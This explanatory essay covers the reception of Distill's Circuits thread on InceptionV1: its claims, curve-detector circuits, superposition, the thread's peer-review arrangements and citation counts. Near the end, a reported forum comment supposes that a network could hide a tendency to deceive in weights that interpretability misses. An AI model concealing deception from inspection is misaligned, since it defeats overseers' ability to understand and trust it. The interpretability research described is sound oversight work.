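# How machine learning and computer vision researchers received the 2020 Circuits thread

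## What was the Circuits thread, and what did it ask of vision researchers?

The Circuits thread is a series of nine linked articles about the inner workings of neural networks that recognise images. Distill, an online machine learning journal, published them between March 2020 and April 2021. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, on an interpretability team that Chris Olah had started. They tried to find out what each neuron in one image classifier, InceptionV1, responds to and how the connections between neurons produce that response.

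The Circuits thread was about computer vision, but most of the research that grew out of it was in other areas. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of "mechanistic interpretability", the usual name today for explaining a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and describes a movement that began in computer vision and turned to language models in 2021. How vision researchers received the thread depended partly on its claims and on how much work it called on others to do.

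### Networks, neurons and weights

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. In between, the numbers pass through a sequence of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron is a small formula. It multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by a set of numbers, the weights, adds up the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative:

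y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. If a weight is positive, activity in the earlier neuron increases activity in the later one, and researchers say the earlier neuron excites the later one. If the weight is negative, the earlier neuron inhibits the later one.

The weights start as random values, and training automatically adjusts them a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes on labelled photographs. InceptionV1's photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Training rewards only correct labels, so whatever the neurons in the middle of the network come to respond to is a by-product that researchers have to discover afterwards.

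The thread studies convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. A neuron in such a network works like a template that slides across the image, treating a curve in the top left corner the same way as an identical curve in the bottom right. The connection from one neuron to another is a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for example, with one weight for each relative position. Much of the thread consists of pictures of these grids.

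InceptionV1 was already an old network when the thread began. Szegedy and colleagues had presented it in 2015 at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could consider studying them all. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides for vision researchers, Olah (2020) estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers. The slides give no criterion for "quite well", and the team acknowledged elsewhere that it had spent only a few minutes on many of the early-layer neurons, so the figure is best read as a progress report.

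### The three claims

The first article set out what the rest of the thread would try to support. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, though often a single neuron will do.
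2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: some features and the weighted connections between them.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The authors called this universality.

Olah and colleagues called all three of their claims speculative. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong. They also noted that their own first and third claims had precedents.

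The evidence for the claims was uneven. For features, the authors cited thousands of hours of looking at neurons, and concluded that the typical neuron, or at least some other direction in the layer, is understandable. For circuits, they had a few worked examples from one network. For universality, they said they had only anecdotal evidence. A couple of low-level features seemed to recur in several architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They said a proper test would first show that the same feature, not merely a correlated one, forms in many models, and then that the same weights connect such features in each model.

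Ten months later Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, came closer to that test for one family of neurons. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other, as where a sharp object meets an out-of-focus background. They found fifteen of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, and similar ones in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also decomposed the incoming weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, and each time recovered one high-frequency and one low-frequency component in a similar arrangement. This is decent evidence for one early feature and its wiring, but it leaves open whether anything similar holds for detectors for dog heads or cars.

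### The nine articles

Olah is a co-author of all nine articles, and his entry in an online bibliography, ML Anthology's *Olah, Chris*, dates four of them to 2020 and five to 2021. In order:

1. *Zoom In* states the three claims and illustrates them.
2. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers into families.
3. *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, examines ten neurons that respond to curves.
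4. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, documents rotated, rescaled, mirrored and recoloured copies of the same feature, along with the symmetric weights that connect them.
5. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* covers the neurons that respond to a change from fine to smooth texture.
6. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, traces how earlier neurons produce the curve detectors and rebuilds them by hand.
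7. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), by Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, collects techniques for drawing and reading the weights between hidden layers.
8. *Branch Specialization* (2021), by Voss, Goh and colleagues, reports that related neurons gather in the same branch when a layer splits into parallel branches.
9. *Weight Banding* (2021), by Petrov, Voss and colleagues, investigates why weights near the end of many vision networks form horizontal bands.

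Three of these, the two on curves and the one on high-low frequency detectors, each focus on a single family of neurons. The pieces on equivariance, branches and banding look for structure on a larger scale. The branch result is one of the few in the thread reported with a probability. Voss and colleagues found that all 30 neurons they classed as curve-related in one layer were in a branch holding only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons, and they put the odds of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10²⁰. They also noted that this branch has larger convolutions than its neighbours, which is a confounder.

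### How earlier curve detectors make later ones

The curve detectors are the thread's most detailed example. InceptionV1 has ten of them in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the ten cover most orientations.

Before looking at any weights, Cammarata and colleagues tried to establish that these neurons really respond to curves. They used feature visualization, in which a program starts from noise and changes the image step by step to activate a chosen neuron more strongly. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the program was also set to favor variety. They also rotated photographs and saw one detector stop firing as the next began. They drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted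 more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images with no curve.

Images that strongly activated the neuron nearly always contained curves. Weak activations were less clear, and they make up most of the neuron's activations because strong ones are rare. Weighted by their contribution to the neuron's average output, images with curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. "Curve Detectors" attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Some images labelled as having no curves did turn out to contain faint ones, but 55% is still much lower than the name "curve detector" might suggest.

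Next come the weights. The layer before, mixed3a, already contains cruder curve detectors. Olah and colleagues, in the equivariance article, picked four orientations 90 degrees apart and laid out the weights from each earlier detector to each later one. Earlier detectors excite the later detector with the same orientation, and the positive weights lie along the curve itself. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it, again along the curve. If s(p) is the output of the same-orientation detector at position p in the grid, and o(p) that of the opposite one, the later neuron computes roughly

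y = max(0, Σ w(p)·s(p) − Σ v(p)·o(p) + r)

where w and v are positive along the curve and close to zero elsewhere, and r stands for all the other inputs.

Suppose the later neuron responds to arcs that bulge upward, like a rainbow. When such an arc appears, the earlier upward-arc detectors fire at several points along it, where w is large, and the products add up to a strong response. If the picture is turned upside down, the earlier downward-arc detectors fire instead. Their contribution is negative, so the total falls below zero and the neuron outputs nothing. In effect, the later neuron detects small pieces of curve that line up into a longer one. The earlier detectors also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees. The later ones don't, and inhibition from the opposite orientation is the sort of wiring that would remove this response.

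When the later neuron's preferred orientation is rotated by 90 degrees, the pattern of weights rotates with it. The network learned the rotated copies of its features, and the matching rotation of their weights, in training. Its convolutional design guarantees copies of a feature at every position, but not at every orientation.

The diagrams make the network look tidier than it is. The authors acknowledged choosing the four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. Each detector also has many small incoming weights whose role they did not work out. The grids in the diagrams show the product of two successive sets of weights and leave out the step between them that sets negative values to zero.

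*Curve Circuits* describes a check that avoids some of these problems. The team wrote the weights of an artificial network by hand, using only the algorithm they believed the original used, and compared the two networks on synthetic curves. The artificial detectors approximated the original ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Olah, the reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the numbers. The algorithm is therefore enough to produce something that behaves much like a curve detector, but the small weights leave room for doubt about the stronger claim that the original network does nothing else with these neurons.

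### Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Some neurons are harder to interpret than curve detectors. *Zoom In* describes one in a later layer that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Feature visualization showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all of them. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic and describes them as a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them could reflect any of 25 pairs of meanings, so researchers can't interpret it as they would the weight between two curve detectors.

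Olah and colleagues explained this as superposition, in which a feature is spread over several neurons that also serve other features. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars quite cleanly, responding to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The weights into the next layer spread this car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, because later layers can still distinguish them. Features can share neurons this way because an n-dimensional space, though limited to n mutually perpendicular directions, has exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

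Superposition is a problem for studying networks neuron by neuron, but not for the thread's first claim, which was about directions. In 2020 the team had no reliable way to find the right directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later tried sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a layer's activity by combining a few features at a time from a large learned set. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. They also revealed more curve detectors in the gaps between the known orientations, so the original inventory was incomplete even for the thread's showcase example.

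### Interpretability in vision around 2020

Most interpretability research in vision at the time had a different aim. The dominant tools were saliency methods, which mark the pixels that most influenced a network's output, often by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting heat map of a single image can suggest that the network relied on a dog's snout, but it doesn't show how the network recognises snouts.

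These methods were also losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven papers from 2016 to 2020 as signs of growing scepticism, with titles such as *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* and *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. In 2024 posts that they reproduce, Olah said he introduced the term "mechanistic" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps in particular. Shortly before Olah left Google Brain, a senior colleague who had been put off by saliency maps told him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and Olah wanted people with that reaction to give his work a second look. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the thread with the first public use of "mechanistic interpretability". The phrase they quote from *Zoom In*, "mechanistic implementations of neurons", comes from its contributions note, so the label was hardly prominent in 2020.

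Vision researchers had also studied single neurons before. Bau and colleagues presented Network Dissection at CVPR in 2017. Their method compares the image regions where a neuron fires strongly with regions that people have labelled as, say, a wheel or a striped texture, and gives the neuron the label with the best overlap. It runs automatically on whole networks, but it can only assign concepts already on its list, and it does not analyze the weights. The Circuits team compared its own labels with such results and found that neurons that appeared to detect curves were weakly matched to various objects. One neuron, whose best match was "cat", seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left.

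The thread added an analysis of the network's weights. Researchers often printed the first layer's weights as images, which are easy to read because those weights connect directly to pixel colours. Weights in later layers mean little without knowing what the neurons they connect respond to. Voss and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody before the circuits project had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

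Many vision researchers doubted that the neurons in these networks were very meaningful. Olah and colleagues described a body of work suggesting that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns people can't perceive, and that neurons that seem interpretable may be misleading. They chose to study curves partly with these skeptics in mind. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors and many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, while curves lay in between.

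The Circuits thread started with computer vision, which was central to machine learning in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that in that year's proceedings of ICML, a general machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any of the ACL conferences, where language researchers publish. Citations to a venue are a crude measure of attention, but an image classifier was then the obvious model to reverse engineer, with vision researchers the natural people to check the results.

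### What readers had to accept

Olah and colleagues asked readers to accept three hypotheses, and also to accept that an individual neuron, or even an individual weight, deserves serious and lengthy investigation. Vision researchers were used to judging an interpretability method by a benchmark or a user study. Olah and colleagues proposed the standards of natural science instead, and defended qualitative findings as a legitimate part of it. They treated a statement about a circuit as a falsifiable empirical claim, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. In an example from Olah's slides, removing a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

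Studying neurons this closely took a lot of time. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to spend a week on the curve family, but it took them months. They had worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper, but came to think that a complete treatment would take a book. They added that a glance at a neuron's feature visualization and its top images usually gives the main idea, so not every family would need months.

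The value of such work depends a good deal on universality, the claim with the least evidence. If the same features and circuits recur across models, researchers can learn something about newer classifiers from a careful study of ten neurons in an old one, and could hope to compile what Olah and colleagues called a "periodic table of visual features". If they mostly don't, Olah's group conceded, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that those stop changing every year.

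## How were the articles reviewed and published?

The Circuits thread appeared as a set of web pages in Distill, a peer-reviewed journal that sent ordinary submissions to outside reviewers. The thread was an exception, because the people who had already written for it decided which articles to add. Under the rules, an independent editor would step in only if they disagreed.

### Review of ordinary articles

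Shan Carter and Chris Olah launched Distill in March 2017. HPCwire (2017) reported that they thought many significant contributions, such as explanations, visualizations and interactive articles, failed to count as "real academic contributions" because researchers had nowhere to publish them. They hoped a journal would give this work the standing of a normal paper, so Distill had an ISSN, a Library of Congress registration and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers.

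Distill's guidance for authors described three stages for an ordinary submission. An editor first took a few weeks to judge whether the article suited the journal. The editor then brought in outside reviewers, and this stage took roughly another one to three months. After publication, readers could raise objections, and the journal could display a serious one in the article's margin if the author did not address it.

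Reviews took place on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each article had its own repository, or project folder, where reviewers posted their comments as "issues". When Distill published an article, it also made its repository public so anyone could read the reviews. If an article wasn't published, its authors could keep the repository private.

Distill's reviewers filled in a worksheet with eleven scores from 1 to 5. One score was for the significance of the contribution, which didn't have to be a new result, and five were for communication, including the diagrams. The other five covered scientific integrity: whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the authors were critical of their own limitations, how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results, whether the authors cited relevant work, and their overall honesty. Under the worksheet's criteria,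 authors could include conjecture if they labelled it clearly, and an article could have a narrow scope if its topic was valuable. A detailed article on ten curve-detecting neurons could have done well by these criteria. This may not be a coincidence, since Olah, Carter, Ludwig Schubert and Gabriel Goh, who all later wrote for the thread, had given feedback on the worksheet.

Conflicts of interest came up often because the community was small. By August 2018 the journal had published only 12 papers, and the editors acknowledged in an update, Distill (2018), that authors and editors often knew each other. Editors could not take part in reviewing their own articles. The other editors chose an acting editor from the research community who was independent of the authors, and disclosed the acting editor's name if the article was published.

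Editors had also coached authors before deciding whether to accept their articles, sometimes spending 20 to 80 hours on one article. The 2018 changes removed this mentorship from the official policy, but editors still put significant work into each article. Sam Greydanus recalled that Olah and others spent a lot of time teaching him the skills he needed to write *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020). He advised prospective authors not to expect the process to be like writing a conference paper.

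### How articles joined the thread

The 2018 update contained some of the reasoning behind the thread. The editors worried that their high standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were mature, and they wanted more short articles on narrow topics. Threads were an experiment in publishing work earlier. Each would combine short articles and critical commentary with a group chat channel on Slack. Distill planned to try two threads and then reconsider, and the organisers admitted that the format might be terrible. They described the Circuits material as early-stage exploratory research.

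Anyone could suggest an article in the Slack channel. Previous authors in the thread then decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor settled any disagreement. This sensibly let a small group publish quickly, but it provided little independent scrutiny. Olah, Carter, Schubert, Goh, Nick Cammarata and Michael Petrov wrote the first three articles together, so the rule, taken literally, required only their own approval for the second and third.

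Two of the six, Carter and Olah, were also Distill's editors-in-chief, along with Arvind Satyanarayan, a data visualization researcher who joined in 2018. Carter co-wrote at least four of the thread's articles. Satyanarayan was not an author, but Olah and colleagues thanked him for comments on *Zoom In*. Cammarata helped draft the editorial team's 2021 announcement that the journal was going on hiatus, which suggests he had some role at Distill by then but doesn't show that he was an editor when the articles came out. An "uninvolved editor" would have been hard to find among the three editors-in-chief, though Distill could have brought in someone from outside, as it did for ordinary articles.

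The admission rule did allow newcomers, and many people took an interest. In his 2020 slides, Olah counted more than 300 members in the Slack channel, about 20 of them active. He also counted around ten researchers, from several institutions, working on circuits projects, and mentioned "multiple unpublished drafts". *Curve Circuits*, published in January 2021, put the membership at over 600.

Few of these people became authors. The recommended citation for the whole thread lists the six original authors and three others, Chelsea Voss, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues said they were looking forward to future articles in the thread with work by Stefan Sietzen, a member of the channel who had developed many of their ideas, but the citation does not include him. Olah co-authored every article, so the thread never published one fully independent of the group that started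 it.

### How this differed from conference review

At a large machine learning or vision conference, several reviewers first assess a paper separately, then discuss it in writing and send a recommendation to the program chairs, who make the final decision. ICLR's organisers, who run one of the main machine learning conferences, tell reviewers to determine whether a submission contributes new knowledge and enough value to the community. Distill's reviewers had a similar job, but an editor chose them for each article, and they gave much more weight to how well it explained things. For the thread, previous authors used their discretion, and the rule did not specify any criteria.

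The main vision conferences also use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Distill's guidance had no step for hiding authors' identities. Authors submitted a GitHub repository and worked with the editors by name. The thread's authors and potential critics talked in the same Slack channel. This probably made the feedback quicker and more useful, but someone hoping to publish in the thread might have hesitated to tell its earlier authors that their whole approach was mistaken.

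Distill kept a better public record of its reviews than most conferences. Vision conferences have generally published accepted papers without the reviews, though ICLR makes its reviews public. Readers of an ordinary Distill article could look up the reviewers' objections and the authors' responses. The thread's rule created no such record, because the important discussion could take place in a chat channel.

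### Evidence of outside review and commentary

Distill may have had some thread articles reviewed anyway, but there is no clear evidence that it did. Distill's list of GitHub repositories shows four issues for *Curve Detectors*, one for *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and none for *Curve Circuits*. These counts can't show whether the articles were reviewed, because an issue might be a review or a reader pointing out a typo, and GitHub's listings normally leave out closed issues. Some ordinary articles also have only one or two issues.

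Olah and colleagues received comments from outside their team. They thanked several neuroscientists for pointing out weaknesses in their methods. Brian Wandell, for example, had pressed them in 2019 about their use of tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as a stimulus changes, and about the importance of studying families of neurons. The team also thanked Christian Szegedy, first author on the InceptionV1 paper, in a long list of colleagues and friends who had offered support and comments.

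The people who gave feedback on later articles came from a small pool. *Curve Circuits* thanked ten people for detailed feedback, five of whom Cammarata and colleagues had already thanked in *Curve Detectors*. The three people who commented on a draft of *High-Low Frequency Detectors* were all among the ten. None of these acknowledgments mentions formal reviewers, but this is weak evidence that there were none. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019), an ordinary Distill article, also thanked two colleagues for reviewing early drafts but did not mention the journal's reviewers.

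The organisers promised critical commentary from experts in adjacent fields, to appear between the articles, but the thread's index contains nine articles and no comments. Distill numbered the thread's contributions in sequence in their DOIs, and *Curve Circuits*, the sixth article, has the number 006, so the first six contributions included no separately numbered comment. Someone could still have published a critique elsewhere, or made one in the Slack channel, where later readers were unlikely to find it.

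Distill had published this kind of exchange before. When a 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues caused a debate about the patterns image classifiers rely on, the journal ran a set of responses from other researchers and a rebuttal. Critics therefore had a recent example of what a comment in Distill could look like. They may have been less interested in the Circuits claims, or the team may not have recruited them persistently enough, but the record doesn't show which.

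Some people discussed the thread on other sites. Soon after publication, a post on the forum LessWrong presented Olah and colleagues' three claims and praised them as concrete and testable. The post recommended the thread but did not offer the expert criticism the organisers had asked for.

### Publishing the same work at a conference

From its launch, Distill refused articles that were identical or substantially similar to work published elsewhere. The editors explained in their 2018 update that to give unconventional work academic standing, they needed readers to see Distill as a primary publication, not a place for blog posts accompanying papers. They were also cautious about articles that had appeared only informally, such as on the preprint server arXiv.

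A Circuits author who also wanted a conference paper would have faced restrictions whichever was published first. If the conference paper came first, Distill could accept only a substantially different article. If the Distill article came first, the conference's rules could block the paper. The robotics conference RSS, for instance, rejects submissions that closely match a previously published version, and vision conferences have similar rules. The machine learning journal TMLR has more explicit rules. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* prohibits reusing text, figures or results from an archival, peer-reviewed publication, but allows reusing work from a preprint or a non-archival workshop.

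The team could have posted its curve detector results as a preprint and then submitted them to CVPR. After publishing them in Distill, it would probably have needed substantial new results for a CVPR paper. A program chair might still have decided that a thread article was closer to a preprint than to a journal paper, because thread articles could be published without outside review.

The rule did not stop the team from giving talks. In 2019, before *Zoom In* came out, Olah presented its ideas in a keynote at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI. He also spoke to vision researchers at CVPR 2020, using slides based on the thread. They could hear about circuits at their own conference, but the proceedings had no paper from the talk for them to cite.

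### The hiatus and the dispute over editors' articles

On 2 July 2021, less than three months after the last Circuits article, the editors announced that the journal would stop accepting submissions for a year, and perhaps indefinitely. It has not reopened. They explained in Distill (2021) that they no longer believed in the idea behind the journal. They had come to think that liberal institutions took good unconventional work seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones were not persuaded even when a journal published it. They thought the main obstacle to such articles was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills they required. They now recommended self-publication for most articles.

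The editors gave no data on how institutions treated Distill articles, so this is their impression from running the journal. If they were right, the journal's name added little to the standing of the Circuits work, while its rules still made a conference version harder to publish. That would not necessarily have reduced follow-up in vision, since researchers can build on an article wherever it appears.

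Another reason was that several of the volunteer editors had burned out and reviews had become slow. For some early articles, the editors had spent more than 50 hours each improving diagrams, writing and structure.

The editors also responded to criticism that Distill published too many of their own articles. Some critics saw this as a kind of corruption that used the journal to promote the people who ran it. The editors replied that few researchers had both the interest and the skill to write such articles, so it was natural that many authors were editors. Some authors became editors only later. The editors pointed to the journal's large readership and to positive informal comments, and suspected that it had many satisfied readers for every critic. They also said they had held back several editors' articles because of how publishing them would look, even though they believed readers would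 have found them valuable.

This reply makes a good case that the articles were useful, but it does less to answer the complaint about independence, because an article can become popular without serious scrutiny. The editors had a better answer for ordinary articles, which was that acting editors handled conflicts of interest. That safeguard was much weaker in the Circuits thread, where Olah was an editor, an author of every article and one of the people who decided what to admit. The editors did not discuss the thread specifically. It was labeled experimental and exploratory, which gave readers some warning.

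The editors allowed existing threads to continue during the hiatus, but no further Circuits articles followed, and some of the planned work never appeared there. Olah and colleagues had intended to return to a circuit for dog heads facing left and right, and to test their account of it by editing the weights. Cammarata and colleagues had planned three articles on curves, the third of which would compare curve detectors across models.

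## Who cites the thread, and for what purpose?

Other researchers have probably cited the Circuits articles several hundred times. This estimate is rough because it comes from citation totals for the thread's authors, which include some of their other work. It also doesn't show why people cited the articles, since a passing mention in an introduction counts the same as a year spent checking the thread's findings in another network.

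### Estimating the number of citations

OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, records how many citations each work received in each of the last ten years. The website Rankless uses this data to profile individual researchers, but its totals combine everything a person has written, so they don't show how often *Zoom In*, any of the other eight articles or the thread as a whole has been cited. Crossref and Semantic Scholar keep their own counts for single articles, and a reliable number would require comparing all three databases.

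Cammarata's profile comes closest to a citation count for the thread, because he published little else. In mid-May 2026, Rankless' *Nick Cammarata* credited him with 614 citations across ten works. Of these, 301 were "indexed", meaning they came from papers in the index that had themselves been cited. This stricter count probably understates recent interest, because new papers often haven't had time to be cited.

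Neither number is a count for the thread. ML Anthology lists twelve publications by Cammarata: the nine articles, the thread's index page, and two articles outside the thread, "Multimodal Neurons" and *Understanding RL Vision*. Rankless lists Jacob Hilton, the first author of *Understanding RL Vision*, as one of Cammarata's co-authors. Hilton did not write for the thread, so at least one of the ten works comes from outside it. The ten works therefore include at most nine of the thread's ten entries, and OpenAlex must have left out at least one entry or merged it with another. The thread's real total could be higher or lower than 614, depending on what is missing.

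Chelsea Voss's citation count gives some idea of which articles received the citations. She co-wrote the last six articles but none of the first three, and Rankless' *Chelsea Voss* credited her with 162 indexed citations. The works she wrote with Cammarata therefore have at most 162 between them, so at least 139 of his 301 come from works he wrote without her. In ML Anthology's list, those are the first three articles of the thread and *Understanding RL Vision*.

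This calculation assumes that OpenAlex credits Voss with everything the two of them wrote together, but it probably doesn't. She is an author of six thread articles and the index page, yet her profile has only seven works, including at least one ICML paper, so at least one thread item is missing. Still, researchers usually cite the introduction to a project more often than the detailed articles that follow it, so *Zoom In* probably has the largest share of the citations.

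### Comparison with earlier interpretability work

Several of the thread's authors had already written widely cited articles. Chris Olah's Rankless profile labels three of his works "hit papers", from 2016, 2017 and 2018. Ludwig Schubert's profile lists two, including *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 Distill article that popularized the technique of that name. The page plots his hits on a scale that runs to 400 citations but gives no exact figure. Shan Carter's profile lists one, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 Distill article. None of the profiles labels a thread article a hit.

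| Author | Works in the indexed count | Total citations | Indexed citations | Years of hit papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | 10 | 614 | 301 | none |
| Voss | 7 | about 1,600 | 162 | none |
| Carter | 10 | about 1,300 | 649 | 2018 |
| Schubert | 18 | about 2,500 | about 1,300 | 2017, 2018 |
| Olah | 20 | about 15,900 | about 2,200 | 2016, 2017, 2018 |

The total for Voss, Carter, Schubert and Olah covers more works than the indexed count, which is partly why the two can differ so much.

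An exact citation count is available for *Activation Atlas* (2019), another Distill article by several of the same people, which arranges thousands of feature visualizations into a map of what a network can represent. It had 82 indexed citations in Rankless' *Zan Armstrong*, while Cammarata's ten works averaged 30 each. *Zoom In* could easily have as many as *Activation Atlas*, but the more specialised articles probably don't.

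These comparisons favor the older articles. *Feature Visualization* had more than two years to gather citations before the thread began, and it offers a technique that people can apply to their own network in an afternoon. Researchers with many different aims tend to cite articles like that, whereas a detailed account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 is mainly useful to someone interested in curve detectors or in the general approach.

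For vision researchers, it would be more informative to compare the thread with Network Dissection and Grad-CAM, a 2017 saliency method that produces a heat map from a network's last convolutional layer. Other groups developed both, so they don't appear in these profiles. Filling in the missing counts from Google Scholar would be misleading, because Google Scholar includes a much wider range of documents than OpenAlex.

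### One thread with several DOIs

Distill published the thread in a way that splits its citations across several DOIs. On the index page, *Thread*, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) ask readers to cite the thread as a single work with its own DOI. Olah and colleagues' introductory article and *Curve Circuits* each have their own DOI too. Someone who wants to credit the whole project could reasonably cite the index page, the introduction or both.

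The combined total would count a paper that cites *Zoom In*, *Curve Detectors* and *Curve Circuits* three times. To find the number of papers that cite the thread, someone would have to download the list of citing works for every DOI and remove the duplicates. They would also have to match preprints with their published versions, because a database can store the two as separate works.

The references are easy to confuse. "Cammarata et al., Distill, 2020" could mean the index page or *Curve Detectors*, and "Olah et al., Distill, 2020" fits three articles. If a reference includes a web address but no DOI, the database has to identify the article from its title. Rankless warns of other problems with OpenAlex data, including incomplete records, mistakes in telling authors apart, uneven coverage of journals and delayed updates.

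### Sorting the citations by field and venue

The author profiles don't break down the thread's citations by year or venue, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that the main vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV) produced almost no direct follow-up.

Automatic field labels can be wrong. Rankless files one of Cammarata's ten works and one of Voss's seven under "General Health Professions", though nothing in the thread concerns health care. The simplest explanation is that the software misclassified something they wrote together, and *Weight Banding* is a likely candidate. OpenAlex also describes a machine learning model that assigns subject labels, called concepts, to each work. Whenever it assigns a concept, it adds the broader concepts above it, even if the model scored those near zero. Anyone who used such labels to separate vision papers from language papers would need to check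 many of them by hand.

Sorting by venue avoids some of these errors. A paper at CVPR is almost certainly about vision, and one at ACL about language. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are general machine learning conferences that accept papers on images, text and much else, so a high citation count there could reflect interest among vision researchers, language model researchers or both.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists eleven milestones in mechanistic interpretability, including the introduction of circuits in 2020, with InceptionV1 as the model. None of the other ten names a vision network, and most concern language models or small transformers, the type of network that language models use. This is weak evidence that the idea of circuits was taken up mainly in research on language models. The list is no substitute for a breakdown of citations, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka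 may have overlooked vision papers that attracted less attention.

### Counting papers on mechanistic interpretability

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also tried to count publications in the whole field by searching Scopus, Web of Science and PubMed. In Web of Science, the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. "Explainable artificial intelligence" returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. In 2024, the database had about 85 papers on explainable AI for each one that used the newer phrase.

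The mechanistic interpretability counts for the three years add up to 35 publications, but a search on 17 April 2025 found only 24 in total. The review does not explain the difference, which might come from searching on another day or with other settings. The general conclusion holds either way, since both counts are tiny next to those for explainable AI.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found a clearer upward trend in Scopus, where their search included preprints. The number of papers grew notably from 2020 onward, which they link to the introduction of the term in connection with neural networks. The thread may have contributed, but machine learning research also grew rapidly over the same period, and a count of papers that contain a phrase can't separate the two effects.

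They identified two opposite problems with searches like these. The first, which they call broadness, is that the searches return unrelated papers, because scientists in many disciplines look for mechanisms. PubMed returned mostly medical papers, such as one that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The second, exclusion, is that the searches miss mechanistic interpretability research that doesn't use the name. Adding "machine learning" to the search removed many of the medical papers but could not recover the missing interpretability papers.

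The search can also miss relevant papers, which is the more serious problem for anyone looking for the thread's influence on vision. A vision researcher who read *Zoom In* in 2020 and then traced a circuit in another network could have written up the result without using the search phrase. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that much of the field's work appeared on blogs and forums, which these databases don't cover. Their counts are therefore better evidence of how many authors adopted the label than of how many did this kind of work.

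### Early attention outside academic papers

Some of the earliest public discussion of the thread was in a post by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who recommended Olah and colleagues' three claims. The post appeared on LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems safe. Hubinger was sympathetic to their article. He had previously written about Olah's belief that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and put understanding first, and he presented the article in that light.

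Commenters on the post raised technical questions that a reviewer might have asked. One worried that researchers could learn to find plausible explanations for 95% of a network's weights but miss something important in the other 5%, such as a tendency to deceive. Another suggested rebuilding only the part that researchers understood and measuring how much performance fell. A large drop would count against the claim to understand the network. Cammarata and colleagues later did something similar when they rebuilt one family of neurons, the curve detectors, by hand.

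Another commenter doubted the claims because of residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to the output of earlier layers. The commenter took the success of very deep residual networks as a sign that they change the data gradually, which would be hard to describe as a series of readable steps. The thread later partly answered this objection by reporting high-low frequency detectors in a residual network, though these detect a simple feature fairly early in the network.

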